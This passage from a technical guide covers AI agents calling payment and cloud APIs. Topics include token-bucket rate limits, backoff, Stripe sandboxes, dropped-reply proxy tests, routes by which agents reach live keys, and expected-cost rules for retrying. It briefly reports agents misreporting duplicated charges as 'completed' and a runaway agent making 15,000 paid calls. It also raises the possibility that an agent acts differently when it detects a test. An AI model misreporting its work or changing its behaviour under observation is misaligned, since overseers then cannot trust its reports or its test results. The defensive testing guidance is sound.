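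A limit on what the agent spends on its language model would not have prevented this. As Kelly points out on the blog of Waxell, a software vendor, such limits apply to calls to the model's provider, and the servers were on a different bill.

### How a token bucket works

The launches, status checks and deletions in these examples also count towards the cloud provider's rate limits. Many services, including EC2, enforce these limits with a *token bucket*, where the tokens are permits to make a request. They are unrelated to client tokens or the tokens of a language model.

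A bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. Each request takes one token, and the service refuses a request that finds the bucket empty. If the bucket held *n*₀ tokens and nobody has made a request for *t* seconds, it now holds

*n* = min(*b*, *n*₀ + *r* × *t*)

If a bucket with *b* = 50 and *r* = 10 starts full and an agent sends 80 requests at once, the first 50 succeed and the other 30 fail. Two seconds later the bucket holds 20 tokens, so 20 of the 30 could succeed on retry. If the agent waits five seconds instead, the bucket is full again. Over a minute, the agent can make at most 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 successful requests.

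The bucket allows short bursts while limiting the average rate. Increase, a company that sells a banking API, explains in *Rate limits* that its customers can briefly exceed 100 requests per second if their average stays below that.

### How long to wait after a 429

A refused request normally gets a 429, and on a service like Stripe it is safe to retry. Some services specify when to retry in a `Retry-After` header, as a number of seconds or a date. *Rate limiting*, from the payment company Paddle, tells clients to wait as the header specifies. Increase puts the wait in seconds in the response body, and its example is 30 seconds.

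A 429 can have causes other than the number of requests. Stripe's *Rate limits* lists a separate header that gives the reason, such as too many requests to one endpoint or too many in progress at once. If that header is missing, another request may have locked the same object. Sending the requests for that object one at a time will then help much more than sending fewer requests overall. The harness should pass these headers on or act on them itself.

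Without a stated time, the usual method is exponential backoff with random *jitter*. Before retry number *k*, the client waits

*w*ₖ = *u* × min(*M*, *B* × 2^(*k*−1))

where *B* is the starting delay, *M* is the longest delay allowed, and *u* is a new random number between 0 and 1 each time. With *B* = 1 second and *M* = 30 seconds, four retries might go like this:

| Retry | Longest possible wait | Random number *u* | Actual wait | Total waiting time |
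|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0.62 | 0.62 s | 0.62 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 0.25 | 0.50 s | 1.12 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 0.80 | 3.20 s | 4.32 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 0.45 | 3.60 s | 7.92 s |

The randomness matters when many clients fail together. Suppose 100 agents find the bucket from the last example empty, and all wait exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between attempts. After the first second there are 10 tokens, so 10 agents succeed and 90 fail. Two seconds later, those 90 retry and find 20 tokens, so 70 fail. Four seconds after that, the 70 retry and find 40 tokens, so 30 fail. The last 30 succeed 15 seconds after the start, although the bucket had produced enough tokens for all 100 agents after 10 seconds. By then the agents have made 190 failed retries. Random waits spread the retries out, so fewer of them reach an empty bucket.

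If the service sends a `Retry-After` header, the client should wait at least that long, plus a random delay. Otherwise, all the clients that were told to wait 30 seconds at the same moment will retry together.

A client can also keep its own token bucket and slow down before the service rejects any requests. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes an optional mode in which the client library does this, adjusting the refill rate according to how often AWS rejects its requests. This is better than relying on the model to limit its own request rate, since the model has no information about what other programs are sending.

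### When the agent uses up the customers' share

Stripe's standard limit is 100 requests per second for the whole account in live mode, and 25 for most individual endpoints. The shop's checkout and its agent share the 100-request limit.

Suppose the checkout makes 70 requests per second on a busy afternoon, spread over several endpoints. The agent starts comparing old invoices with payments and adds 60 more. Stripe accepts 100 of the 130 requests and refuses 30, or 23%. If the refusals fall evenly, about 16 of the checkout's requests fail every second. Some of these will be customers' attempts to pay. The agent's task may finish only a little late, with no sign in its report that it cost the shop any sales.

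Giving the agent its own API key doesn't solve this. A separate key is useful for limiting permissions and for tracing requests, but the limit usually belongs to the account:

- Checkout.com's *API rate limits* applies its limits across the entire account, not to each credential.
- Klarna measures them per merchant. Once a merchant exceeds the limit, Klarna refuses all further requests until it resets.
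- AWS counts EC2 requests per account and region, whether they come from an application, the command line or the web console. An agent that polls too fast can therefore slow down the engineer who is trying to stop it.

Stripe recommends holding background jobs, such as mass refunds, to part of the maximum rate so that live charges still succeed. In the example, a client-side bucket that limits the agent to 20 requests per second would bring the total to 90, and no customer would notice. The invoices would take three times as long, which hardly matters because nobody is waiting for them. All copies of the agent must share that bucket, because five agents with 20 requests per second each would use up the whole allowance again.

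Stripe also limits how many requests may be in progress at once, by default 50 in live mode, so slow requests can reach this limit even at a low rate. Stripe names list requests as a typical cause. A careful agent makes list requests after a timeout to check for lost charges, so many agents doing this during an outage could slow the recovery for everyone on the account.

### What comes back and what doesn't

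A per-second limit recovers almost immediately, but an agent can use up other things that take much longer to return, or never do.

| What the agent has used up | When it comes back |
|---|---|
| Stripe's requests per second | Generally after one second |
| Stripe's 20 new invoices per subscription per day | The next day |
| Stripe's allocation of reads over 30 days | Gradually, as old reads drop out of the period |
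| Money spent on paid calls | Never, unless the vendor agrees to a credit |
| Access to a paused or banned account | When a person restores it, if anyone does |

Stripe's read allocation is easy to overlook. It allows an average of 500 reads per transaction over a rolling 30 days, with a minimum of 10,000 per month. A business with 15 transactions a month gets the minimum. If its agent checks the status of one payment every five seconds and never stops, it makes 17,280 reads a day and exhausts the month's allocation in about 14 hours, without coming near the per-second limit. Using webhooks instead of repeated checks avoids nearly all of these reads.

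Paid calls can become expensive at a similarly modest rate. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting anomalies in a ledger when it reached a corrupted value that its formatting tool couldn't handle. It kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000 and disrupting live transactions.

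That is an average of at least four calls per second, at roughly $3.30 each. Every payment company's limit in this section except Paddle's standard one would easily have allowed that rate, because rate limits are meant to prevent overload and don't cap the customer's bill. Exponential backoff would not have helped much either if the calls succeeded and only the repair failed. The agent needed a maximum number of attempts per record or a maximum cost for the task, with the harness stopping it and asking a person once it reached that limit.

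Providers are less tolerant of clients that ignore their limits. Checkout.com may change an account's limits if it detects abuse, which would affect the live product as well as the agent. The DN42 community banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could take part, so backoff could not restore the agent's access.

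## What can an agent safely try in a vendor's test mode, and what does the test leave out?

The agents in the DN42 and ledger cases made their mistakes with real money. Many vendors offer a test environment where an agent can charge invoice 1042 a hundred times and nobody pays. An ordinary test there mostly shows that the agent can make a charge. To see what the agent does when the vendor's reply gets lost, the tester has to simulate that failure.

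### A $49 charge in a Stripe sandbox

Stripe places every new account in a sandbox, its name for a test environment. A test charge for invoice 1042 works like this:

1. The developer gives the harness an API key from the sandbox. An API key is a secret string that identifies the caller, and has nothing to do with the idempotency key on a request. According to Stripe's *API keys*, sandbox keys for server code start with `sk_test_` or `rk_test_`, and live ones with `sk_live_` or `rk_live_`.
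2. The agent creates a test customer and pays with a test card. Stripe's *Testing* gives 4242 4242 4242 4242 as a Visa card that always works, with any future expiry date and any three-digit security code. Code should use the ready-made payment method `pm_card_visa` instead of the number.
3. Stripe returns a simulated payment with an ID, an amount and a status. No bank or card network takes part.
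4. The agent can retrieve, list and refund the payment as if it were real.

Other test cards simulate declines and disputes. Stripe's services agreement prohibits testing with a real card in live mode.

The API key in the code determines whether a Stripe charge moves real money. Stripe's dashboard, the website for managing an account, has a menu for switching to a sandbox, but Stripe notes that switching there doesn't affect the code. So a developer can have a sandbox open in the browser while the agent charges real cards with a live key.

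Sandbox objects can't be seen from live mode, nor live objects from a sandbox. This protects real customers from test data, but it can also mislead an agent that checks for a charge before retrying it. Suppose the harness charges a customer with a live key, and the charge succeeds but the request times out. The agent then looks for the charge with Stripe's command-line tool, which is set to a sandbox, finds nothing, and charges the customer again.

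An agent can also get a sandbox without a Stripe account. According to Stripe, the command `stripe sandbox create` returns working test keys, and the sandbox expires after seven days unless somebody claims it. This is probably the safest choice for a first experiment, since there is no live account behind it for the agent to reach.

### General sandboxes and the legacy test mode

Some accounts still have an older environment, the legacy test mode, next to the newer general sandboxes.

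| | General sandbox | Legacy test mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number per account | Up to five | One |
| Settings | Separate from live mode | Partly shared with live mode |
| Who has access | The developer can invite people to the sandbox alone | Everyone, with the same role as in live mode |
| Version 2 of the API | Supported | Partly supported |
| Can the developer delete it? | Yes | No |

The main danger in Stripe's legacy test mode is the settings it shares with live mode. Payments are simulated, but a changed setting may also apply to live mode. Many dashboard pages show a notice and disable the live settings. If a page shows neither that notice nor a test data banner, Stripe tells users to assume that their changes affect live mode too. An agent that works through the dashboard in a browser could easily fail to notice whether either is present, and change something for real customers while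 trying out an option.

Stripe's *Sandboxes* recommends general sandboxes for new integrations, with separate ones for a developer's own experiments and for automated tests. The older test mode is useful mainly for integrations that already depend on it and for features that the newer sandboxes don't support.

### Emails that still go out

By default, Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox, so no receipt goes out when the agent pays a test invoice or finalises one through the API. But anyone using the dashboard can still manually send an invoice, or a receipt for a paid one, and Stripe will deliver it. If the test customer has a real customer's email address, that person gets a receipt for a payment they never made. Testers can avoid this by using their own team's email addresses.

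Creating a sandbox can itself send an email. Platforms where users build apps with an agent can create Stripe sandboxes for those users. Stripe's *Create claimable sandboxes for your app-building platform's users* explains that Stripe immediately emails a sign-up link to the address in the request, then sends a reminder a week before the sandbox expires. An agent shouldn't make up that address.

The largest gap is that Stripe's test mode doesn't cover other services. In the invoice errand, the agent sends the receipt through a separate mail service. If it uses a test key for the payment and an ordinary login for the mailbox, it sends a real email about a simulated charge.

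### Differences between test and live

No bank takes part in a sandbox payment, so a passing test gives little information about how often live calls time out, how long a late charge can take or which cards a real bank will refuse. Some products do even less in a sandbox. Stripe's identity checks, for example, don't verify anything there.

Test environments can also differ from live ones in how they retry webhooks, which a business may rely on to learn about a charge whose reply got lost. If the business's server is down, Stripe keeps trying to deliver live events for up to three days, according to Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints*, but in a sandbox it makes only three attempts over a few hours.

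Circle's *Webhook retries* gives the exact retry delays for the stablecoin company's payment network. Circle retries a failed notification 6 times in testing and 11 times in production. The sixth retry comes about 77 minutes after the first attempt, and the seventh comes three hours after that. If the business's server is down for the first two hours, the notification never arrives in testing, but in production it arrives on the seventh retry. A developer who saw only the test might build a recovery process that is harmless but rarely needed in the live system.

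Idempotency keys have also had different lifetimes in the sandbox and in production. The August 14, 2024 version of Checkout.com's *Idempotency* listed 24 hours in production and 120 seconds in the sandbox. An agent that retried with the same key after three minutes would have made a second payment in the sandbox but not in production. The versions of February 12, 2025 and January 7, 2026 list 24 hours for both. Checkout.com can still change the period for a production account on request, so a business's production keys may last for a different time than its sandbox keys.

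The sandbox caused false alarms because it kept idempotency keys for only a short time. A sandbox that kept keys longer than production does would be worse, because a retry could pass the test and then charge the customer twice in production.

Checkout.com also changed its response to a repeat request that arrives while the original is still running, from a 429 in August 2024 to a 409 by February 2025. An agent that had learned from Stripe that a 429 means nothing happened would have drawn the wrong conclusion from Checkout.com's 429. Test results can go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed, so it is worth rerunning the tests from time to time.

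### How to lose a reply on purpose

Test cards can produce a success, a decline or a dispute, but the agent gets a reply in each case. To see what an agent does when no reply arrives, a tester can put a proxy between the harness and Stripe. The proxy is a small program that forwards requests and replies and can withhold some of them. Stripe's own rules for idempotency keys and lists then apply, unlike in LIMBO.

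The test for invoice 1042 has five steps:

1. The tester creates a new test customer in a general sandbox and confirms that it has no charges.
2. The tester points the harness at the proxy instead of Stripe and asks the agent to charge $49 for invoice 1042.
3. The proxy forwards the request. Stripe creates the simulated charge and replies, and the proxy logs the reply without passing it on.
4. After 30 seconds the harness reports a timeout to the model. From then on the proxy passes everything through, so the agent can list charges, try again or ask for help.
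5. When the agent has finished, the tester lists the customer's charges over a separate connection and counts them, including any that the agent refunded.

There should be one charge. If there are two, the proxy's log shows whether the agent left out its idempotency key or changed it. If there are none, the test itself went wrong, because the first charge should have been created before the agent got the timeout.

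The proxy should hold back only the reply to a charge that succeeded. If it held back the error from a malformed request, the test would measure how the agent recovers from a request that could never have charged anyone. When the agent's first attempt contains a mistake, Li's LIMBO returns the real error and saves the planned fault for the next matching call.

If the proxy drops one reply and the client library retries automatically, the second attempt gets through and no error reaches the model. This is a useful test of the library, but not of the agent. If the library retries up to twice, the proxy has to drop three replies before the model gets a timeout.

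### Delayed, missing and repeated requests

An agent that gives up after every timeout would pass the test above because the charge has already gone through. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in RetryBench by scoring each decision in every hidden situation that fits the evidence. A tester can do something similar by changing what the proxy does.

The last three columns of this table show how many charges to expect from each of three simple agents. The first agent sends an idempotency key from the start and retries with it until it gets a reply. The second sends no key, lists the charges after a timeout and retries if it finds none. The third sends no key and never retries.

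| What the proxy does | What the harness gets | Same key on every attempt | No key, checks first | No key, never retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the request and drops the reply | Timeout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drops the request | Timeout | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds the request for 90 seconds, then forwards it | Timeout | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Forwards the request twice and returns one reply | Success | 1 | 2 | 2 |

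Only the first agent gets one charge in every row. An agent that gives up fails the second row, and one that trusts an empty list fails the third. The results for the third row assume that the agent checks and retries within the 90 seconds.

The three timeouts must look the same to the agent, with the same wait and the same error text. Li made the responses identical down to the byte, so that an agent couldn't tell the cases apart by accident. In the third row, the tester also has to wait for the proxy to release the delayed request before counting the charges. A tester who counted after one minute would find one charge and miss the second.

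The result in the last row may overstate the agent's ability. Stripe's libraries can add an idempotency key to each call, so an agent that uses one of these libraries may pass without choosing a key itself.

Another useful variant replaces the reply with a 500 error. The proxy has to return the same 500 to every request with that key, because Stripe completed the original request and would answer a forwarded retry with the saved success. The agent would then never face a saved 500, which is what makes a new key tempting. With the repeated 500, the tester can see whether the agent looks for the charge or changes the key. LIMBO didn't include this case, so even a model that did well there should be tested on it.

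Passing a retry test on Stripe doesn't guarantee that an agent's retries are safe with every vendor. Checkout.com saves a result under an idempotency key only if the request succeeded. After a 4xx or 5xx response, it attempts the payment again if it receives the same key. If the first attempt had charged the card before the error, an agent that correctly reused its key might still charge the customer twice.

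#### How many runs are enough?

A model can act differently on each run, so one pass is weak evidence. If an agent creates a duplicate in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, 20 runs will all pass 36% of the time. It takes about 60 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. It takes about 600 to be equally confident that it is below 0.5%, the rate LIMBO found for frontier models after a lost reply.

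Each run should use a new customer. Stripe warns that what happens to a test card in one test can affect later tests with the same card, so independent tests need different cards. The tester should also spread the runs out, because Stripe's sandboxes have rate limits and are not meant for load testing. A rate-limit error (HTTP 429) during a run would add a second fault that the tester didn't plan.

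The agent may also detect that the money isn't real. Stripe's objects have a `livemode` field, which is false for test objects, as in the example in Stripe's *The ClaimableSandbox object*. An agent that reads this field might be less careful than it would be with a paying customer, or more careful if it infers that someone is checking. The proxy could remove the field from replies before they reach the model, which takes little work and makes the test more realistic.

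### Test tools for email, text messages and servers

Other kinds of service have their own test tools, though few offer a complete copy of the live system. The table describes three well-known tools as their vendors documented them in 2025.

| Tool | How the caller turns it on | What happens | Can it test recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SES mailbox simulator (email) | By writing to a special address | Amazon accepts the email and imitates a delivery, a bounce or a spam complaint | Yes, if the tester counts the accepted emails |
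| Twilio test credentials (text messages) | By using separate credentials | Twilio checks the request and returns a simulated message, but changes nothing in the account | Only partly, because there is no message for the agent to find |
| Amazon EC2 dry run (servers) | By adding the `DryRun` parameter to the request | Amazon checks whether the caller may launch the server, and doesn't launch it | No |

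The second column matters most for agents. Stripe and Twilio tie the test to the credentials, which the harness can hold so that the model can't change them in a tool call. The mailbox simulator depends on the recipient's address, so a model that picks the address can send a real email to the customer. EC2's dry run depends on one parameter in each request, and an agent that omits it launches a real server. The harness should therefore set the simulator address or the dry-run parameter, rather than leaving it to the model.

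Twilio's test credentials limit what the dropped-reply test can show, because an agent that gets a timeout and looks for its message will never find one, whether or not Twilio accepted the request. The tester couldn't tell a careful agent from a careless one, since both would send again. Counting requests at the proxy would reveal the second request, but not whether the agent would have stopped if it had found the first message.

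A successful EC2 dry run returns an error, `DryRunOperation`, which an agent could mistake for a failure. The error means that the agent has permission to launch the server, but it doesn't guarantee that one will be available later. Because a dry run creates no servers, it also can't test whether an agent can find and clean up servers it has lost track of. To test that kind of recovery, a developer needs real servers, ideally of the cheapest type and in an AWS account that contains nothing else. At one cent an hour each, a hundred duplicates would cost $1 an hour.

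### How an agent ends up in live mode

Few people would deliberately give an untested agent a live key. It is more likely to find one, or to use a tool that somebody else has connected to the live account. Stripe's tools allow this in several ways:

- **An environment variable.** Stripe's command-line tool uses the key in `STRIPE_API_KEY` before any other setting. If a developer has left a live key in that variable, the agent can select a sandbox and still act on the live account.
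- **A shared configuration file.** The tool can store a test key and a live key in the same file. In Stripe's example, the command that lists the settings prints both, so an agent that runs it to investigate an error could get a live key in its conversation.
- **A switch.** When the agent names an account, `stripe switch` selects a sandbox by default, but adding `--live` selects the real account if the user has authorised it.
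- **A broad consent.** Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that a user can give an agent access to live accounts and sandboxes on the same consent page. The server's general write tool can then create, change or delete many kinds of object.

According to Stripe, the command-line tool also has the same dashboard role as the person signed in. An agent that runs it on an administrator's laptop has an administrator's permissions.

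Agents can also expose live keys. Stripe staff describe a developer whose coding agent put the live secret key into the code of a web page, where any visitor could read it. Attackers found the key and began making requests to the account.

### What each safeguard prevents

No single safeguard covers all these routes.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An environment with only test credentials | Live charges, because the agent has no live key to find | Someone adds a live key later |
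| A restricted API key | Actions outside the permissions the developer chose | Duplicates of the actions it allows |
| A check of the key's prefix | A start with a live key in place of a test key | Use of the wrong sandbox, or of another key the agent finds |
| An access policy on the live key | Use of the key from an unapproved network | Mistakes made from an approved server |

Separate credentials are the strongest of these for testing. On the app-building platforms mentioned above, Stripe requires the agent to use its own restricted key, while the app it builds gets a different one. When the user is ready to take real payments, the platform needs a separate authorisation for the live account, so the agent's sandbox access doesn't extend to real money. Paddle separates live and sandbox access by how the agent connects. Since August 4, users have been able to connect an agent to its live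 MCP server by authorising it in a browser, while the sandbox server still takes an API key, according to Paddle (2026).

A restricted key limits what an agent can do in either mode. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes three levels of access for each kind of object: none, read and write. An agent that only compares invoices with payments needs only read access, and a read-only key can't charge anyone, whatever the agent concludes from an empty list. But the agent in the invoice errand needs permission to create payments, and that permission also lets it charge the $49 a second time.

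The prefix check takes a few lines of code. Before the agent starts, the harness reads the API key and stops unless the key begins with an approved test prefix. The code should list the prefixes it accepts, because a check that rejects only `sk_live_` would let through live restricted keys (`rk_live_`) and keys for a whole organisation (`sk_org_`). The list should also include `rkcs_test_`, the prefix in Stripe's example of a sandbox created without an account. For the dropped-reply test, the proxy is a good place for the check because every request passes through it.

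A key's prefix doesn't show which sandbox it belongs to. Stripe's example is an automated test that retrieves the account and confirms that its display name is `dev-sandbox`. The test only reads data, so it is safe to run even if the key is wrong. Checking `livemode` on the first charge would be too late, because the charge would already have been made.

Once an agent works in live mode, a business can require a person to approve some of its actions before they go through. Stripe lets an administrator tag a restricted key as belonging to an agent, and its MCP server was due to stop accepting full-access keys and untagged restricted keys in December 2026. Tagged keys come with default approval rules. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, these cover refunds, payouts, transfers and subscription cancellations, but not new payments. Unless the business adds a rule for payments,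 an agent that charges a customer twice needs approval only for the refund.

An administrator can add a rule for new payments that applies only to large amounts or to an unusual number of requests in a given period. The limit on the number of requests is better suited to a retry loop, because each charge in the loop may be only $49. The rule works even in a business with one employee, because Stripe treats the agent as a separate party whose requests the owner can review.

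When an action needs approval, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and sends a request to the reviewer. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action automatically, up to 14 days later. An agent that treats the error as a failure and retries could leave two requests for the same charge in the queue, and a busy reviewer might approve both. The harness should record the first request as pending and wait for the event that reports the result.

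## What should an agent do when there is no key and the outcome is unknown?

Many services accept no idempotency key, including the most widely used email interfaces. Where a service does accept one, adding a key after the timeout doesn't help, because it can't protect a first request that went out without it. The agent then has five choices:

| Choice | When it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | The original never takes effect | A duplicate, if it did or still will |
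| Check, and retry if nothing is there | The outcome is already final and the read is up to date | A duplicate, if the original is still in flight |
| Wait, then check | The outcome becomes final and visible during the wait | An even later commit, and a delayed task |
| Ask a person | The person can find out more than the agent can | An interruption, and perhaps no answer |
| Stop and report the outcome as unknown | Somebody follows up | The work stays undone |

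Some payment companies also let the agent cancel the original payment. Adyen's *Cancel* (2023) explains that a business can cancel an uncaptured payment within 24 hours of authorisation using the reference it set in the original request, so the agent doesn't need the payment ID from the lost reply. This is safe only if every payment request has a unique reference. If the cancellation arrives before a delayed payment request, there may be nothing to cancel, so the agent should wait for the webhook that confirms the cancellation before it charges again.

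### How long is long enough to wait?

Li tested having the harness enforce the wait instead of relying on the model to wait. When an agent tried to repeat a write with an unknown outcome, the harness held the repeat until an assumed time limit had passed, then checked the service's records. It let the repeat through only if the records showed no effect from the original write.

The software counted from when the agent sent the original request and added the read's documented lag. With an assumed limit of two minutes and a Sent folder that can be two minutes behind, it would check at 12:04:00 for an email sent at 12:00:00.

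Four models ran on both types of late commit in LIMBO, one with a fixed 90-second delay and the other with a long-tailed delay of up to 2 hours. Half of the long-tailed delays were under about 6 minutes, but 18% were over an hour. The times below are average simulated minutes per episode.

| Rule | Exactly once, fixed delay | Time | Exactly once, long-tailed delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
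| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | – | – | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |
| Perfect knowledge of requests in flight | 100% | 2.3 | 99% | 19.5 |

With the fixed delay, a two-minute wait nearly always worked. It did better than keys, because agents didn't always reuse their keys. A one-minute wait was almost useless, because it ended 30 seconds before the original request took effect.

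Waiting is much less attractive when delays are long-tailed. Under the distribution Li chose, doubling the wait covers only about 13 percentage points more of the delays. An hour's wait still left 16% of episodes with a duplicate, while keys with the guard left a smaller share in a minute and a half.

No delay in LIMBO exceeds two hours, so a two-hour wait should have covered them all. An agent on a real service can't count on such a limit unless the vendor documents one, and Li's impossibility proof depends on whether the limit exists. Still, a 50-minute wait is not always a problem. A customer who needs a login code can't wait that long, but the charge for invoice 1042 can, and the agent can work on other invoices in the meantime.

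### Weighing a duplicate against an omission

If waiting can't give certainty, the agent has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the chance that the original has taken effect or still will, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *M* the cost of an omission, meaning that the required action never happens. Assume that a retry would succeed. The expected costs are then:

- Retry: *p* × *D*
- Stop: (1 − *p*) × *M*

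Retrying is cheaper when *p* × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *M*, which rearranges to

*p* < *M* / (*M* + *D*)

Suppose a duplicate of the $49 charge costs the business $60, mostly in staff time and goodwill, since refund fees are small. An omission costs $20, because someone has to notice the unpaid invoice and collect the money later. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25, so the agent should retry only if *p* is below 0.25.

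Suppose that 60% of timed-out charges never take effect, 30% have already taken effect and appear in the records, and 10% will take effect late. The agent checks an up-to-date list of charges and doesn't find this one, which rules out the second case.

| State of the original | Before the check | After an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Never takes effect | 60% | 60/70 = 86% |
| Took effect and is visible | 30% | 0% |
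| Will take effect late | 10% | 10/70 = 14% |
| ***p*** | **0.40** | **0.14** |

Before the check, retrying would cost $24 on average and stopping would cost $12, so the agent shouldn't retry yet. If the check returns an empty list, retrying costs $8.57 on average and stopping costs $17.14, so the agent should retry. Checking first and retrying only if the list is empty costs $6 on average, because 30% of the time the agent finds the charge and has nothing left to do. This saves $6 on average compared with stopping without checking, and requires one read.

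A lagging list is less useful. If it misses a third of the charges that have gone through, an empty result leaves *p* at 20/80, exactly the threshold, so the agent gains nothing by retrying. If the agent instead waits longer before checking an up-to-date list, and half of the late charges take effect during the wait, the average cost falls from $6 to $3.

The same evidence leads to a different decision for a mass mailing. Suppose sending every customer a second copy would cost $2,000 in complaints and lost subscribers, while a missed newsletter still costs $20 because someone can send it tomorrow. The threshold drops to 20/2,020, or about 0.01. With *p* at 0.14, a retry costs $286 on average and stopping costs $17, so the agent should stop. A retry would be justified only if a missed newsletter cost more than $333.

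Waiting longer could bring *p* below 0.01, but only if about 94% of the late mailings had taken effect and become visible before the check.

### When is it worth asking a person?

If a person can reliably find out whether the action went through, asking them avoids the risk of both a duplicate and a missed action. Asking is the best choice if it costs less than both retrying and stopping. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, a five-minute question costs $5 and a fifteen-minute one costs $15.

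| After an empty, up-to-date check | $49 charge | Mass mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | $8.57 | $285.71 |
| Stop | $17.14 | $17.14 |
| Ask, if it takes 5 minutes | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Ask, if it takes 15 minutes | $15.00 | $15.00 |

If getting an answer takes five minutes, the agent should ask before retrying either the charge or the mailing. If it takes fifteen minutes, the agent should retry the charge without asking, but still ask about the mailing.

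People also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the helper's reliability in a rule for a junior agent that can pass its work to a more reliable senior one. At its last step, the junior should escalate if its confidence is below

*q* − *γ*/*L*

where *q* is the chance that the helper gets it right, *γ* (gamma) is the price of asking and *L* is the cost of an error. For a person who is right 95% of the time, a $5 question and a $60 duplicate, the threshold is 0.867. The agent is 0.857 confident that a retry of the charge won't create a duplicate, so it should ask, but only just.

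Asking an employee is worthwhile only if they can get better evidence than the empty list the agent already saw, such as the payment company's request log or an answer from its support team.

The agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. They divide the cost of a question into notifying the person, answering and the delay to the task. An agent can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds one. If the notification costs $1 and the answer $4, a withdrawn question costs only $1.

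Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier. For invoice 1042, this suggests asking a person soon after the first empty check if a person will probably have to settle it anyway. The agent can then move on to the next invoice while it keeps checking for the charge.

They also prove that ranking each agent's question separately can't always give the best order, because answering one question delays the others. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 synthetic cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model is about missing information, such as a buyer's preferences, and assumes answers are always correct. But agents probably compete more for a person's attention after timeouts, because an outage can leave many of them with the same question at once.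 A harness could combine 40 such questions into one list.

### Should an agent ever retry without proof?

The expected-cost rule conflicts with RetryBench's strict rule, which forbids any retry without a valid key or proof that the original request ended without taking effect. The strict rule would block the retry of the $49 charge even if a duplicate would cost very little.

Suppose a business has 1,000 timed-out charges in a year, in the proportions above, and the agent finds 300 of them on the list. Retrying the other 700 creates 100 duplicates, which cost $6,000. Leaving all 700 alone means 600 unpaid invoices, which cost $12,000. Asking someone about each one costs $3,500 if an answer takes five minutes and $10,500 if it takes fifteen. Asking is therefore the cheapest option when answers take five minutes, but when they take fifteen it costs $4,500 a year more than retrying.

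Payment companies sometimes accept the risk of a duplicate themselves. Gr4vy makes software that connects shops to payment services, and its guide *Handling transaction timeout* covers a customer whose payment times out and who then chooses to pay again. The shop should send the second payment with a new key, and cancel or refund the first if it turns out to have succeeded. Gr4vy apparently prefers a possible refund to a lost sale. But in this case the customer decided to pay again, and the shop keeps checking whether the first payment succeeded, whereas an agent that retries and moves on does not.

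The main argument for the strict rule is that *p* is seldom known, least of all during an outage. Asking the model for an estimate is unlikely to help:

- In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that judged its work after finishing predicted a 77% success rate, when the actual rate was 22%.
- *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, whichever of three methods the researchers used to elicit it.
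- *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents by rewarding confidence that matched the eventual result. They got better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts, and *p* concerns a single attempt.

These studies measured how confident models were about completing a task, not about whether a timed-out request had succeeded. But a model has even less evidence about a request still in flight than about its own work.

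A better source for *p* is the business's own record of how earlier timeouts turned out. How much data it needs depends on the stakes. For the $49 charge, retrying is cheaper unless the original charge is more than a third as likely to go through late as to never go through. In the example it is a sixth as likely, so an estimate that is off by nearly a factor of two still leads to the right choice. For the mailing, the business would need about 300 empty checks with no late commit afterwards to be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, and few businesses send enough mass mailings to collect that many.

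The strict rule therefore seems a reasonable default, especially for mass mailings and other actions that nobody can undo. A business can allow exceptions for small, refundable charges where it has the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter still, and would have a person confirm every irreversible action before the first attempt, however confident the agent is. That is sensible for a mailing to 50,000 people but excessive for individual receipts, and a person who approves hundreds a day will soon stop reading them.

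The harness should enforce whichever rule the business chooses. Li added reliability advice to some prompts, including a rule that agents must escalate or report uncertainty if they couldn't confirm that the first attempt at an irreversible action had failed. With that advice, average operator time per episode fell from 0.6 to 0.3 simulated minutes, so the agents apparently asked for help less. They may have treated an empty list as confirmation that the first attempt had failed.

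### What an honest final report contains

An agent that stops has to tell someone, or the invoice may stay unpaid for months. For invoice 1042, the final report could read:

> **Status: partial.** The outcome of the $49 charge for invoice 1042 is unknown. The agent sent the request at 12:00:00 and got no reply within 30 seconds. The list of charges was empty at 12:05 and 12:35. The agent has not resent the request and has held back the receipt. The charge may still appear, so someone needs to search the payment company's records for "invoice 1042" before charging the customer.

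The status matters most, because many people will read nothing else. "Completed" would hide the problem, as it did in most of LIMBO's episodes with duplicates. "Failed" is also wrong, and could lead an employee to charge the card again by hand. Readers can use the times to judge how much the empty lists prove, and the last sentence is there to prevent the most likely mistake. If the agent did retry, the report should mention both attempts, even if only one charge has appeared so far.

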